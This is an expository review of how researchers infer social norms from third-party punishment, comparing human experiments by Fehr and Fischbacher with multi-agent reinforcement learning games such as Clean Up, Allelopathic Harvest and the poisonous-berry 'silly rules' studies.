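# Third-party punishment as evidence of norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

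## Why punishment by bystanders is taken as evidence of a norm

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Some researchers use it to study how social norms, the informal rules that members of a group enforce on one another, could arise among agents that start with no prior knowledge. They judge whether a norm has appeared in a simulation largely by whether agents punish others for particular conduct, even when that conduct did not harm the punisher.

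Suppose seven agents share an orchard beside a river. Apples grow well only while the river is clean, so an agent has to leave the trees now and then to clean it. One agent never does, and the others begin to zap it, which is researchers' term for hitting an agent with a short-range beam that freezes it or takes it out of the game for a while. The group may have come to enforce a rule that everyone cleans, but the zaps could have other explanations. The agent that never leaves the trees is also the one most often standing next to an apple another agent could eat, so the others may zap it to stop it from eating. Or they may simply zap whatever is nearby, and this agent is always nearby.

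Each agent has a policy, in practice a neural network, that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. After an action the agent may receive a reward, which is a number (1 for an apple, say), and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Rewards further in the future count for less. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 37 percent of an apple now. An agent therefore gains little from cleaning a river unless the benefit comes back fairly soon, and most of the benefit goes to others anyway.

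In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), every agent trains its own network on its own experience and its own reward. It sees only the part of the world around it, and nobody tells it the rules. The other agents are learning at the same time, so an action that earned reward early in training may stop doing so later. The agents are also "model-free", which means they keep running estimates of how well things have tended to turn out and do not plan ahead or reason about what others expect. No designer has given them anything like a concept of duty, and they don't need one to learn to idle less when zaps tend to follow idling.

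### Why a regularity is not enough

Agents that train together often end up behaving alike, and much of that similarity has nothing to do with norms. For example, all seven agents eat apples because eating them earns reward. Other regularities are conventions, patterns of behavior that people or agents reproduce because others already follow them, like driving on the left in Britain. Köster and colleagues treat convention as a matter of degree. They count a group's joint behavior as more conventional the more it differs from what the group would do if its members were wholly uncoordinated. This measure doesn't include punishment, and it doesn't need to, since a driver in Britain has reason enough to keep left when everyone else does.

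*A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) separates conventions, which emerge without enforcement where individual and collective interests agree, from "essential norms", which deal with cases where the two conflict. Its example of an essential norm is carrying your trash home when you could drop it in the street. Cleaning the river is a similar chore. Even if six out of seven agents do it regularly, it could still be a habit that each of them picked up because cleaning happened to benefit an agent in its position.

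In "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod defined a norm as existing to the extent that people in a given setting usually behave in a certain way and others often punish them when they are seen to depart from it. A rival tradition defines norms by what people expect of one another. Axelrod's definition suits simulations because an observer can count both usual conduct and punishment without knowing the agents' inner states. It also makes norms a matter of degree. "Often" has to mean often per departure, because a group in which everyone cleans may go a long time without a single zap, whether it has a very strong norm or none.

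Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast arrived at a related idea in *What is Law?* (2011), while trying to explain law in societies without police or courts. They start from the premise that a legal order sorts conduct into two classes, such as "punishable" and "not punishable", and that people mostly keep to the second. They stress that the sorting is evaluative. Calling a price illegal monopolization, for example, is a judgment about it, not just a prediction that it will probably drive out competitors. They add that the same premise holds for any order based on social norms. Law differs, in their account, because an identifiable body deliberately chooses the classification.

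Their model also shows why the members of a group need to share the classification. Suppose, for illustration, that a seller deals with two buyers at a price of 10 each, that honest performance costs the seller 5.5 per buyer, and that next period's money counts for 90 percent of this period's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5.5. If only that buyer walks away for a period, the seller loses a future profit of 4.5, worth 4.05 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers walk away, the loss is worth 8.1 today and cheating is unprofitable. In general, a lone boycott fails and a joint one works whenever the cost *c* lies between δ*P*/(1+δ) and 2δ*P*/(1+2δ), where *P* is the price and δ is the weight on the next period. In that range, deterrence depends on the buyer who was not cheated, and that buyer has to recognize the same delivery as wrongful.

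Researchers who work with artificial agents have adopted this scheme more or less directly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) defines a norm as the content of such a two-way classification, and considers enforcement by individual agents who punish voluntarily. *Normative Modules* (2024) restates the scheme for generative agents and allows for punishments ranging from criticism to exclusion. For Vinitsky and colleagues, norms are classifiers in the machine-learning sense, functions that assign a label to each input. If a norm classifies conduct, punishment is attractive as evidence because it makes the classification visible, and an outside observer can try to infer the rule from who is punished.

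### Victims and third parties

Inferring a norm from punishment goes wrong if the punishers have other reasons to punish, as victims usually do. A person whose partner has cheated them may punish the partner out of anger, or to discourage the partner from cheating again, and neither motive requires a view about how people in general should behave. A third party, meaning someone who punishes conduct that did not harm them, lacks those motives. This reasoning is behind a set of laboratory experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, which are the closest human model for using punishment as evidence in simulations.

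In the simplest of these experiments, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, had 66 students in Zurich play in groups of three. Player A received 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had no points and no say. Player C had 50 points and could spend them on "deduction points", each of which cost C one point and A three. The players were anonymous and played once, the points were worth real money, and the instructions avoided words like "punish". About 60 percent of the players in C's role punished A at each level of giving below an equal split, although they gained nothing by it and a selfish player would never have done so. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, which cost A 42. Punishment shrank steadily as the gift grew and was close to zero at 50.

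Another experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by keeping their points whatever the other does, though both do better if both give than if both keep. Each player could keep 10 points or give them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points given. When one player gave and the other kept, 11 of the 24 third parties punished the one who kept, and the average across all 24 was 3.35 deduction points. When both kept, only about a fifth of the third parties punished either player, and the average fell to 0.58. Players who gave received almost no punishment. The most informative result for inferring rules from punishment seems to be that third parties punished the same act, keeping, more when the other player had given. This suggests a rule closer to "give if your partner gives" than to "give".

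Fehr and Fischbacher also compared punishment by victims and third parties in another prisoner's dilemma with 94 students. Some could punish their own partner, and others only a stranger in a different group. The design prevented punishers from trading favors. Students punishing their own partner, whether or not they were victims, spent an average of 8.40 points on a partner who kept the money. Third parties spent 3.09 on a stranger who kept the money when that stranger's partner gave. Each point spent took three from the punished player, so keeping the money left a player worse off if the partner could punish, but still better off if only a single outsider could. Third-party punishment was therefore the weaker deterrent, even though it is better evidence of a norm.

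It is unclear how far the Zurich findings generalize. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, ran a third-party punishment game in two villages in the Yasawa Islands of Fiji and found the villagers much less willing to punish than students at Emory University in Atlanta. As the title of their chapter suggests, people can treat each other fairly with little third-party punishment. A lack of such punishment is therefore weak evidence that a group has no shared standard, whereas its presence is stronger evidence that the group has one.

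### Two games in Melting Pot

Much of the work on agents uses games from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing how well learning agents cope with unfamiliar agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, call the physical part of each world, its map and rules, a substrate. Adding a "background population" of already trained agents to a substrate gives a test scenario. In some scenarios, an agent has to pick up the habits and norms of the background population without further training. The first release had over 80 scenarios, and the second, according to *marl-jax* (2023), had over 256 across 50 environments. The worlds are grids that agents see as small colored images. An agent usually sees nine rows ahead, one behind, and five columns to either side (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022), so it can't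 see much of what the others do.

Clean Up is the orchard from the beginning of this section. In the standard game, seven players can collect apples, clean the river with a beam, and zap each other. A clean river helps everyone who eats apples, so each player has an incentive to leave the cleaning to the others. An agent that benefits without cleaning is a free-rider. No agent here is quite in the position of player C in Zurich, because every apple-eater loses a little when one agent idles, and the agents that zap it may gain apples by doing so.

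Allelopathic Harvest replaces the river with berries of several colors. Any agent can replant an unripe berry in a different color, and the chance that a berry ripens on a given step is proportional to the number of berries of its color on the map. The version that Vinitsky and colleagues used has 384 berry sites, three colors and sixteen agents, so berries ripen three times as fast when the whole field is one color as when there are 128 of each. Half of the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. If the agents share the harvest equally, an agent that prefers red still does better in an all-green field than in an even mix, because it gets 1 per berry at three times the rate instead of an average of 4/3 per berry. Every agent would also do better in an all-blue field than in an even mix, although none of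 them prefers blue.

Two problems make this difficult. The free-rider problem arises because planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. The start-up problem comes earlier, when too few agents are contributing for anyone's effort to make much difference, or when they work toward different goals and cancel out each other's efforts. Vinitsky and colleagues say that agents hold back at first out of fear, since their effort may well come to nothing, and later out of greed, once enough others are doing the work.

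A variant of Clean Up combines both problems by having two types of pollution and making apples grow faster the more lopsided the pollution becomes. Agents that clean both types equally get no apples. They have to settle on one type and leave the other alone, so an agent can work hard and still set the group back. An agent that plants green in a field that is turning red does the same. In both games, agents might therefore zap others for two kinds of deviation (conduct that departs from what most of the group does), which are doing no work and doing the wrong work.

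Agents can tell who has worked recently because their bodies change color. An agent that plants a red berry or cleans red pollution turns red, and one that has been eating without working goes back to gray, so a bystander can react to what another agent did recently without having watched it happen. The signal is imperfect because a field that is nearly all one color leaves little to replant, so agents who had done their share would soon look like free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed their agents rapidly recoloring berries, apparently to avoid being taken for free-riders, and changed the game so that eating turns an agent gray less often as the field becomes more uniform.

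## Deciding what counts as a sanction and who counts as a third party

A sanction is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another's conduct, in these studies nearly always by making it lose reward or time. A count of sanctions is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how many opportunities there were. If agents zapped free-riders forty times in an episode, they could have used nearly every opportunity or only one in a hundred. Vinitsky and colleagues deal with this by adding a public record of sanctions to the standard mathematical model of a multi-agent world.

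### The public record

The standard model is the Markov game, in which the next state of the world depends on what all the agents do and partly on chance.

Vinitsky and colleagues add to this a set of sanctioning opportunities, *J*(*s*), which contains the pair (*i*, *j*) whenever agent *i* can punish agent *j* in state *s*, whether or not it does. In their games, this means that *j* is within range of *i*'s beam. The definition doesn't require the two to be close together, and their example is a diner who leaves a one-star review several days after the meal.

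Each opportunity for agent *i* to punish agent *j* has a context, *c*, which is the information *i* had when it decided. In the general definition, this is everything *i* has seen and done so far. The decision, *z*, is 1 if *i* zaps *j* with its next action (a disapproval event) and 0 if it doesn't (an approval event). One step later, every agent receives the full list of entries (*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*). This resembles a database that all the self-driving cars in a city read from and write to.

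Suppose three agents are in a berry field that is turning red. A has been planting red berries and is red, B has been eating and is gray, and C has planted green berries and is green.

At step 1, B is within A's range, but A eats a berry instead of firing. At step 2, A zaps B, which freezes B and puts a mark on it. Meanwhile C has A in range and does nothing. At step 3, A's beam is recharging, B can't act and C has turned away, so nobody is able to punish anybody. At step 4, C turns back, finds A and B side by side, and fires at A to get a berry that A is about to eat. The beam is three cells wide, so it hits B as well. The record then looks like this:

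| Step | Possible punisher | Target | Context (the punisher's view) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A gray agent ahead | 0 |
| 2 | A | B | A gray agent ahead | 1 |
| 2 | C | A | A red agent ahead | 0 |
| 4 | C | A | A red agent and a marked gray agent ahead, with a ripe berry | 1 |
| 4 | C | B | The same view | 1 |

Step 3 has no entries. A is recorded as approving of B's idleness at step 1 and disapproving of it at step 2. C, which planted the minority color, is recorded as disapproving of A for planting the majority color, although C acted only to get the berry. C's recorded disapproval of B was also an accident.

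In practice the data are a little coarser. Vinitsky and colleagues count up to 1,600 possible events in 100 steps of training with sixteen agents, which is one per agent per step rather than one per pair. C's shot at step 4 would be a single event, and its context would not identify C's target.

### Choices built into the record

The designer decides which acts are sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues count zaps as sanctions and assume that all agents know this. Agents in the berry game can also hurt each other in other ways, for example by replanting a berry that another agent has just planted. Among people, undoing a neighbor's work in front of them might be a harsher rebuke than a brief time-out, but here it isn't recorded as a sanction.

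Treating every unused opportunity as approval is a bigger assumption. If an agent follows a free-rider for twenty steps and zaps it on the twentieth, the record contains nineteen approvals and one disapproval of the same conduct. An agent that doesn't fire may have no objection, but it may also be busy eating, since firing uses up a turn, or leaving the punishment to another agent. An agent also sees nine cells ahead while its beam reaches only three, so ignoring a free-rider three cells away counts as approval, but ignoring one five cells away counts as neither approval nor disapproval. The share of opportunities that agents use therefore means little by itself, and comparing it across kinds of conduct is more informative.

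The convention could also have been based on reward. Mahmoud and colleagues describe enforcement as rewarding those who follow norms as well as punishing those who break them. Vinitsky and colleagues note that in a game where agents can reward each other, one could count each reward as approval and each missed chance to reward as disapproval. Doing nothing would then signal disapproval, whereas in the zapping games it signals approval. Vinitsky and colleagues chose punishment because most of the literature on norms is about punishment.

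The decision to zap is also all or nothing, whereas the third parties in Zurich spent less on punishing people who had given more. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) proposes a method that matches the strength of a punishment to the severity of the defection. Graded punishment could in principle provide more evidence about a rule than a yes-or-no zap. However, the method gives agents explicit "defection awareness", so the designer supplies part of the rule.

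Finally, Vinitsky and colleagues reduce the context from the punisher's whole history to a single frame of its current view. This works only because the agents' body colors give visible evidence of past behavior, which the researchers compare to chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie.

How much an agent's color shows about its past depends on the game. In their version of Clean Up, an agent can eat 20 apples in a row before it turns gray. In the berry game, each berry an agent eats turns it gray with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of the most common color. An agent that stops planting will on average turn gray by its first or second berry if the three colors are equally common, but only after about ten if the field is 90 percent red. A bystander in either game cannot tell an agent that has planted fifty berries from one that has just planted its first. Firing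 the beam leaves no lasting trace on the agent that fires it, so a rule against unprovoked zapping would be very hard to pick up from single frames.

### What a zap can mean

Vinitsky and colleagues explain their idea of a sanction with car horns. Drivers honk both to reprimand bad driving and to warn of danger. The situation usually makes clear which they mean, and a driver who worries that it doesn't can add a rude gesture. Vinitsky and colleagues don't consider the intention essential, because another driver may take a warning as a reproach and drive differently afterwards.

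Counting every honk as a sanction is reasonable if the aim is to explain how honking changes the way people drive. It is less helpful for inferring the rules of the road, since an observer who mistook warnings for reproaches would get the rules wrong. Competition makes the inference harder. A driver might honk to hurry someone out of a parking space, and an agent has even more reason to zap a rival, because the zap removes the rival directly.

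In both of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents can fire a beam that extends three cells forward, in the agent's own column and the two beside it, and stops at the first agent it hits in each column. An agent can't fire and move on the same step. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it, and the mark fades if 50 steps pass without another hit. If the target is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps, during which its view is entirely black. The 10-point penalty is large, since an apple is worth 1 point and a berry 1 or 2.

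This looks like a warning followed by a penalty, but the rules don't require the second hit to come from a different agent. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* version of the berry game, the beam recharges in 4 steps, so the same agent could fire again long before its frozen target could get away. The mark also doesn't show why an agent was hit, so one that lost a fight over a berry carries the same mark as one hit for never planting.

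An agent that only wants more berries can therefore use one turn to get 25 steps of undisturbed eating, since the published rules deduct no points for firing. In Köster and colleagues' original version of the game, the beam removed its target for a while, which is just as useful to a competitor. *Melting Pot 2.0* acknowledges that players could use the beam to punish or to compete over berries. Yet in describing one test scenario, it recommends that the residents "take sanctioning actions" against two visitors if they plant the wrong color.

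### Charging the punisher

Some of this ambiguity goes away when the punisher also loses points. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) used a five-player version of Clean Up with a "ticketing" tool. A learning agent lost 1 point for each ticket it sent, and the recipient lost 50. In the parallel experiment with people, the sender lost 4 points and the recipient 40, with each point worth half a penny. As they describe it, a ticket only lowers the recipient's score, so it doesn't remove a rival from the orchard. A player could still profit later if the recipient learned to clean the river or keep its distance. People, unlike agents trained only on their own score, might also send tickets to get ahead of a rival, who loses 40 points to their 4.

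In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), five agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each time one agent punishes another, the punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3. The punisher receives a bonus if the target had defected, meaning that it refused to cooperate with its partner. With a bonus of 7, the punisher loses 3 points overall, and with a bonus of 12 it gains 2.

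When agents lost a net 3 points for punishing a defector, they did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed too. This happened even though punishing a defector also raised the punisher's public reputation, and even in the versions where agents chose their partners by reputation. When agents gained a net 2 points for punishing a defector, all the populations learned to cooperate.

This result makes it harder to interpret costly punishment in simulations the way Fehr and Fischbacher could in Zurich. People there gave up real money for no gain, whereas learning algorithms train agents out of actions that don't increase their reward. If an agent still gives up reward to punish after long training, it probably gets reward back in some other way, such as through a bonus from the designer or a cleaner river later on. A cost does help to rule out zaps that bring immediate reward, but it is weaker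 evidence of disapproval in an agent than in a person.

Even among people, third-party punishers may be repaid in ways that are hard to see. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) revisits a human experiment in which participants sent more money to those who had paid to punish someone as a third party. Its simulated participants, which run on a language model, punished 16 percent less when their decisions were private. The study attributes that drop to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motivation to enforce fairness. The second explanation seems less secure, since a language model might punish in private simply because people in its training data do.

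### Who is a bystander?

The other test of whether a punisher is disinterested is whether the conduct harmed it. Dasgupta and Musolesi call punishment direct when an agent punishes its own partner, and third-party when it punishes an agent for how that agent acted with someone else. Under direct punishment, A and B can punish each other after they play. Under third-party punishment, the simulation randomly picks two uninvolved agents who know what A and B did. One decides whether to punish A, and the other decides whether to punish B.

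Even these outsiders have some stake in the outcome. With only five agents and random matching, an outsider has at least a one in four chance of playing with the same agent in the next episode, and would do better if that agent had learned to cooperate. Fehr and Fischbacher avoided this by having people play once and anonymously.

The distinction between victims and third parties works less well in games that aren't played in pairs. In Clean Up, everyone who might punish a free-rider is also one of its victims, though the loss to each is small. In the version McKee and colleagues used for their learning agents, the apples' growth rate falls linearly from its maximum when the river is clean to zero when 32 percent of it is polluted. Each extra percentage point of pollution therefore lowers the growth rate for everyone by about 3 percent of the maximum.

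Allelopathic Harvest is harder to classify, because planting the minority color harms some agents and can benefit others. The number of berries of one color that ripen on each step is proportional to the square of the number of berries of that color, since each additional berry also speeds up the ripening of the rest. If the agents share the harvest equally, an agent that prefers green loses when someone turns a red berry green only if red berries outnumber green ones by more than about two to one. It would lose with 300 red berries and 60 green ones, but gain with 200 red and 150 green. If it zaps the planter in the second case, and isn't just trying to get a nearby berry, it is punishing an act that benefited it. This would be even better evidence of a rule than punishment by an unaffected bystander, but a researcher would have to check each zap against the state of the field at that moment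 to find such cases.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a game that does have true bystanders. Eight agents collect berries, which are plentiful enough that the agents don't have to compete for them. One kind is poisonous, and after a delay it makes later berries less valuable to the agent that ate it. No other agent loses anything. When the rule against eating the poisonous berry is in force, an agent that breaks it acquires a mark that only the others can see, and the game rewards them for hitting a marked agent. The punisher is therefore unharmed by the violation, as Player C in Zurich was, but unlike Player C it stands to gain from punishing.

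Dasgupta and Musolesi object that this game contains no social dilemma, because an agent that looks after its own interests doesn't reduce anyone else's harvest. The lack of a dilemma seems hard to avoid, because the plentiful food and private harm that make the punishers bystanders also remove the free-rider problem.

The table compares the main games with the Zurich experiment.

| Game | Who the deviation harms | Who can punish | Who can gain from a punishment |
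|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich sharing game, Fehr and Fischbacher | Player B | Player C, at a cost | Nobody |
| Clean Up with fines, McKee and colleagues | Everyone who eats apples | Any of the five players, at a cost | Everyone, if the target starts cleaning |
| Clean Up with two types of pollution, Vinitsky and colleagues | Everyone who eats apples | Any agent with the target in range | A punisher competing for apples; everyone, if the target does useful work |
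| Allelopathic Harvest with 24 players, Köster and colleagues | Everyone, for free-riding; for planting a minority color, it depends on taste | Any agent with the target in range | A punisher competing for berries; agents that want the dominant color to spread |
| Allelopathic Harvest with 16 players, Vinitsky and colleagues | As above | Any agent with the target in range | As above |
| Poisonous berries, Köster and colleagues | Only the agent that eats one | Any other agent nearby | The punisher, if the target has a mark |
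| Prisoner's dilemma with direct punishment, Dasgupta and Musolesi | The partner | The partner | The punisher, if the target defected and the bonus is 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with third-party punishment, Dasgupta and Musolesi | The partner | An outsider picked at random | As above |

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations with the larger bonus, third parties punished more accurately than victims only at first, although one might expect outsiders to be more accurate because they have no grievance. Agents that punished their own partners initially punished many cooperators, but they started to improve after about 140 of the 2,000 episodes and eventually punished only defectors. With third-party punishment, cooperation rose quickly, but the punishers never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors may have become rare before all of the agents had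 seen enough of them to learn whom to punish.

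## Fixing the rule and watching enforcement being learned

In games like Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, an observer has to infer from the zaps whether a rule exists and what it forbids. In the poisonous-berry game of Köster and colleagues, the experimenters choose which berries are forbidden, and the game marks any agent that eats one. Because the rule was fixed in advance, the researchers could watch agents learn to enforce and obey it, and see which came first.

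### The game and its payoffs

Each population has 12 agents, each with its own randomly initialized network. Eight at a time play an episode of 1,000 steps in a small world where berries of 24 colors grow. A berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. The poison sets in a hundred steps after an agent eats one, and later berries give that agent 1 point instead of 4.

A pink berry differs from the others only in color, and the agent has eaten many other berries by the time the harm appears. This makes it very hard to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss. The networks also train on stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and the start of its effects almost never fall within the same stretch.

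Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, there are no rules, so agents are never marked and always lose points for zapping. In the second, the "important rule" applies, and eating a pink berry marks the eater. The third adds a silly rule, which is an enforced rule against harmless conduct. Under this rule, eating berries of one harmless color brings the same mark. Agents can't see their own marks, which disappear once another agent zaps them. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that agents who could see their own marks would solve the credit assignment problem trivially.

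The payoffs from a zap depend on whether the target has a mark:

| Target | Zapper | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The 15 points are the 35-point bounty minus the 20 points an agent loses by firing. If the chance that a target is marked is *p*, an agent expects to gain 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from zapping it, which is positive only if *p* is above 20/35, or 4/7. An agent that cannot yet tell marked agents from unmarked ones should therefore not zap unless more than four in seven of the agents it meets are marked. Chasing a target also takes time, and each berry the zapper misses while doing so raises the threshold by 4/35. Even a certain hit on a marked agent isn't worth missing four berries.

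An agent that eats a forbidden berry gains 4 points and risks losing 35. If we ignore the poison, eating is a net loss on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11 percent. The true threshold is probably lower, because food is plentiful and an agent that passes up one berry soon finds another. But delayed punishment deters less. At the agents' discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 35 points 50 steps later is equivalent to losing only about 21 now, which raises the threshold to 19 percent.

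Punishment is also a much stronger signal than the poison. Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps. The poison reduces its reward from each berry by 3 points, starting a hundred steps after it eats the pink one. At the time it eats the pink berry, the discounted value of those losses is about 11 points. A prompt zap takes away three times as much, and comes soon enough for the agent to connect it with the pink berry.

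### What the agents learned first

Without rules, agents didn't learn to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned never fell. It fell quickly in both conditions with a rule. After the early learning, the groups with a rule also earned more total reward than the groups without one, even counting the reward lost to punishment.

Agents first learned to stop zapping unmarked agents. They learned this fastest in the condition without rules, where zapping is never rewarded. In the other two conditions, hits on marked agents then rose steeply and later declined. During the decline, agents also ate fewer forbidden berries. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell summarize the result as agents learning first to punish violations and then, because of the punishment, to avoid them. The comparison with the groups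 without rules supports the causal claim, since those agents faced the same berries and kept eating the pink ones.

The share of time that agents spent marked fell steadily throughout. This could be because agents broke the rule less often, or because others zapped them sooner, which cleared their marks. Only the number of forbidden berries eaten distinguishes between these explanations.

More surprisingly, when the silly rule added a second forbidden color, agents at first ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one forbidden color, even though twice as many were available, and they spent less time poisoned.

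For the group to benefit, this had to outweigh the extra punishments. Each correct punishment reduces the group's total reward by 20 points, as much as the poison takes off the value of about seven berries. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the total rewards of 15 populations in each condition. Rewards were significantly higher with the silly rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), but only the first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The silly rule therefore raised groups' rewards only in the middle of training, probably because they kept losing points to a rule that had no direct use.

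Köster and colleagues think the silly rule helped by increasing punishment early on. If so, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training should have spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. Under the important rule alone, early punishment and later poisoning had a strong negative correlation (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). With the silly rule added, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), and with 15 populations it could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of those populations punished a lot early on and spent little time poisoned later, so they varied less, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

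Even the strong correlation doesn't show that punishment caused the avoidance. Some populations may learn everything faster, and these would punish more early on and avoid the poison sooner.

### One agent in an empty room

Each agent's behavior in the full game depends on the other seven, so it is hard to tell what any one agent has learned. A skilled punisher will zap nobody in an episode where nobody breaks the rule. An agent might also eat few pink berries because others keep chasing it away.

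Köster and colleagues therefore tested agents one at a time. They saved each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and placed each saved copy in a small, otherwise empty room with one object in front of it. The object was a pink berry, the harmless berry that the silly rule forbids, one of four ordinary berries, or a marked agent. The trial ended when the tested agent ate the berry or zapped the other agent, or after 30 steps. They repeated each trial 20 times and treated a shorter time to eat or zap as a sign of a stronger tendency to do so.

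Every copy has the same chance to eat a pink berry in this room, however rare violations had become in its own population. Nobody in the room can punish an agent for eating, and its network no longer changes, so an agent that leaves the berry alone must have learned to do so earlier. The room is unlike anything the agents saw in training, so a consistent response suggests that they had learned about the object itself and not just a routine for moving around the berry world.

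The results matched those of the full game. Unlike agents trained without rules, agents from both conditions with a rule had learned to avoid the pink berry. Those trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless forbidden berry. They avoided the pink berry more than agents trained with the important rule alone, and they were quicker to zap a marked agent. Readiness to zap marked agents early in training again correlated negatively with later interest in pink berries, at −0.86 (p < 0.0001) under the important rule and −0.46 (p = 0.085) with the silly rule added.

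The probes separate an agent's tendencies from its current situation, but not from its history. Agents from a fast-learning population would still do well on both tests, so the same objection applies to the correlation. The difference between conditions is better evidence for a causal effect, because the experimenters decided which populations had the extra rule.

The probes also lack a test with an unmarked agent, so they show how readily an agent punishes a violator but not whether it would leave an innocent agent alone in the same room. The evidence on that comes from the full game, where hits on unmarked agents became rare.

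### Does enforcement carry over from one rule to another?

Köster and colleagues attribute the silly rule's benefit to a difference between enforcing rules and complying with them. An agent enforcing any rule uses the same skills, which are noticing a violator, chasing it, aiming and firing. Complying requires recognizing the particular forbidden berry before eating it, and knowing that one color is forbidden doesn't help with another. A second rule therefore gives agents more practice at punishing. Once they punish quickly and reliably, every forbidden berry becomes easier to learn about, including the poisonous one.

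The extra marks may help in an even simpler way, by making the reward for punishment easier to discover. An agent that has learned never to fire will not find out that hitting a marked agent is rewarded. With two forbidden colors, more agents are marked early in training, so a stray zap is more likely to hit one and earn the reward.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to other settings, because the game makes enforcement easy to transfer between rules. Both violations produce the same mark, and punishing either one earns the same bounty. An agent can enforce both rules perfectly by zapping anything with that mark, without knowing what either rule forbids. Among people, recognizing a violation is often the hard part of enforcement. A guest who knows how to scold someone for using the wrong fork still has to learn which fork is wrong, and that knowledge is as specific to the rule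 as the knowledge needed to comply.

A more direct test would be to train a population under one rule and then forbid a different berry. If the explanation is right, agents should punish the new violation almost at once but have to learn from scratch to avoid the new berry. Köster and colleagues kept each population in a single condition throughout, so they didn't test this.

An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, indirectly tests whether silly rules work by giving agents practice. If they do, they should help more in crowded worlds, where agents see more violations and don't have to travel as far to punish them. They should also help more when the poison is harder to identify, because a well-enforced rule is then more useful. The researchers varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry colors from 16 to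 28, and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps.

All three changes significantly affected how much the silly rule helped. The effects tended to go in the predicted direction, but none was steady. The benefit was largest with eight players, the number used in the main experiment, and smaller with nine or ten, so the main result may come from a favorable setting.

The same version reports another advantage of the silly rule. Some populations with only the important rule learned to spare unmarked agents and then relapsed into zapping them indiscriminately, but none with the silly rule did. A researcher who measured a relapsing population only once during training could have found either accurate enforcement or something close to random aggression.

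### Silly rules as a test of the group

The idea that pointless rules could be useful came from a simpler model in which nobody has to learn how to punish. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) assumes that some members of a group always punish violations as bystanders and the rest never do. Members know the rules but not what share of the group punishes.

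In each interaction, the model pairs two members at random and makes one the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains *R* if the outsider obeys and loses *R* if not. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Bystanders who are punishers announce this beforehand, which slightly reduces their payoff. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero.

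If a share θ of the members are punishers, an important interaction is worth (2θ − 1)*R* to the victim on average, ignoring any reward lost to announcements. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members can learn about this share from important interactions, but they can lose *R* as victims in the process. In a silly interaction, a member sees whether the bystander is a punisher and risks nothing as a victim.

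Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat silly interactions as additions, so they don't reduce the number of important ones. They show that if announcing is free and nearly all rules are silly, a member loses almost nothing through its initial ignorance. In their proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions before deciding whether to stay, where *d* is the share of interactions that are silly. If *d* is 99 percent, it watches 10 interactions and expects 0.1 of them to be important. If *d* is 99.99 percent, it watches 100 and expects 0.01 to be important. As *d* approaches 1, the member can learn as much as it likes about the group at almost no risk.

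When announcing lowers members' rewards, whether silly rules help depends on how confident members already are about the share of punishers. In simulations of groups of 100, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the true share to 60 percent and made members fairly sure of it from the start, as if each had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules then only lowered rewards, and groups with more of them were more likely to shrink or collapse.

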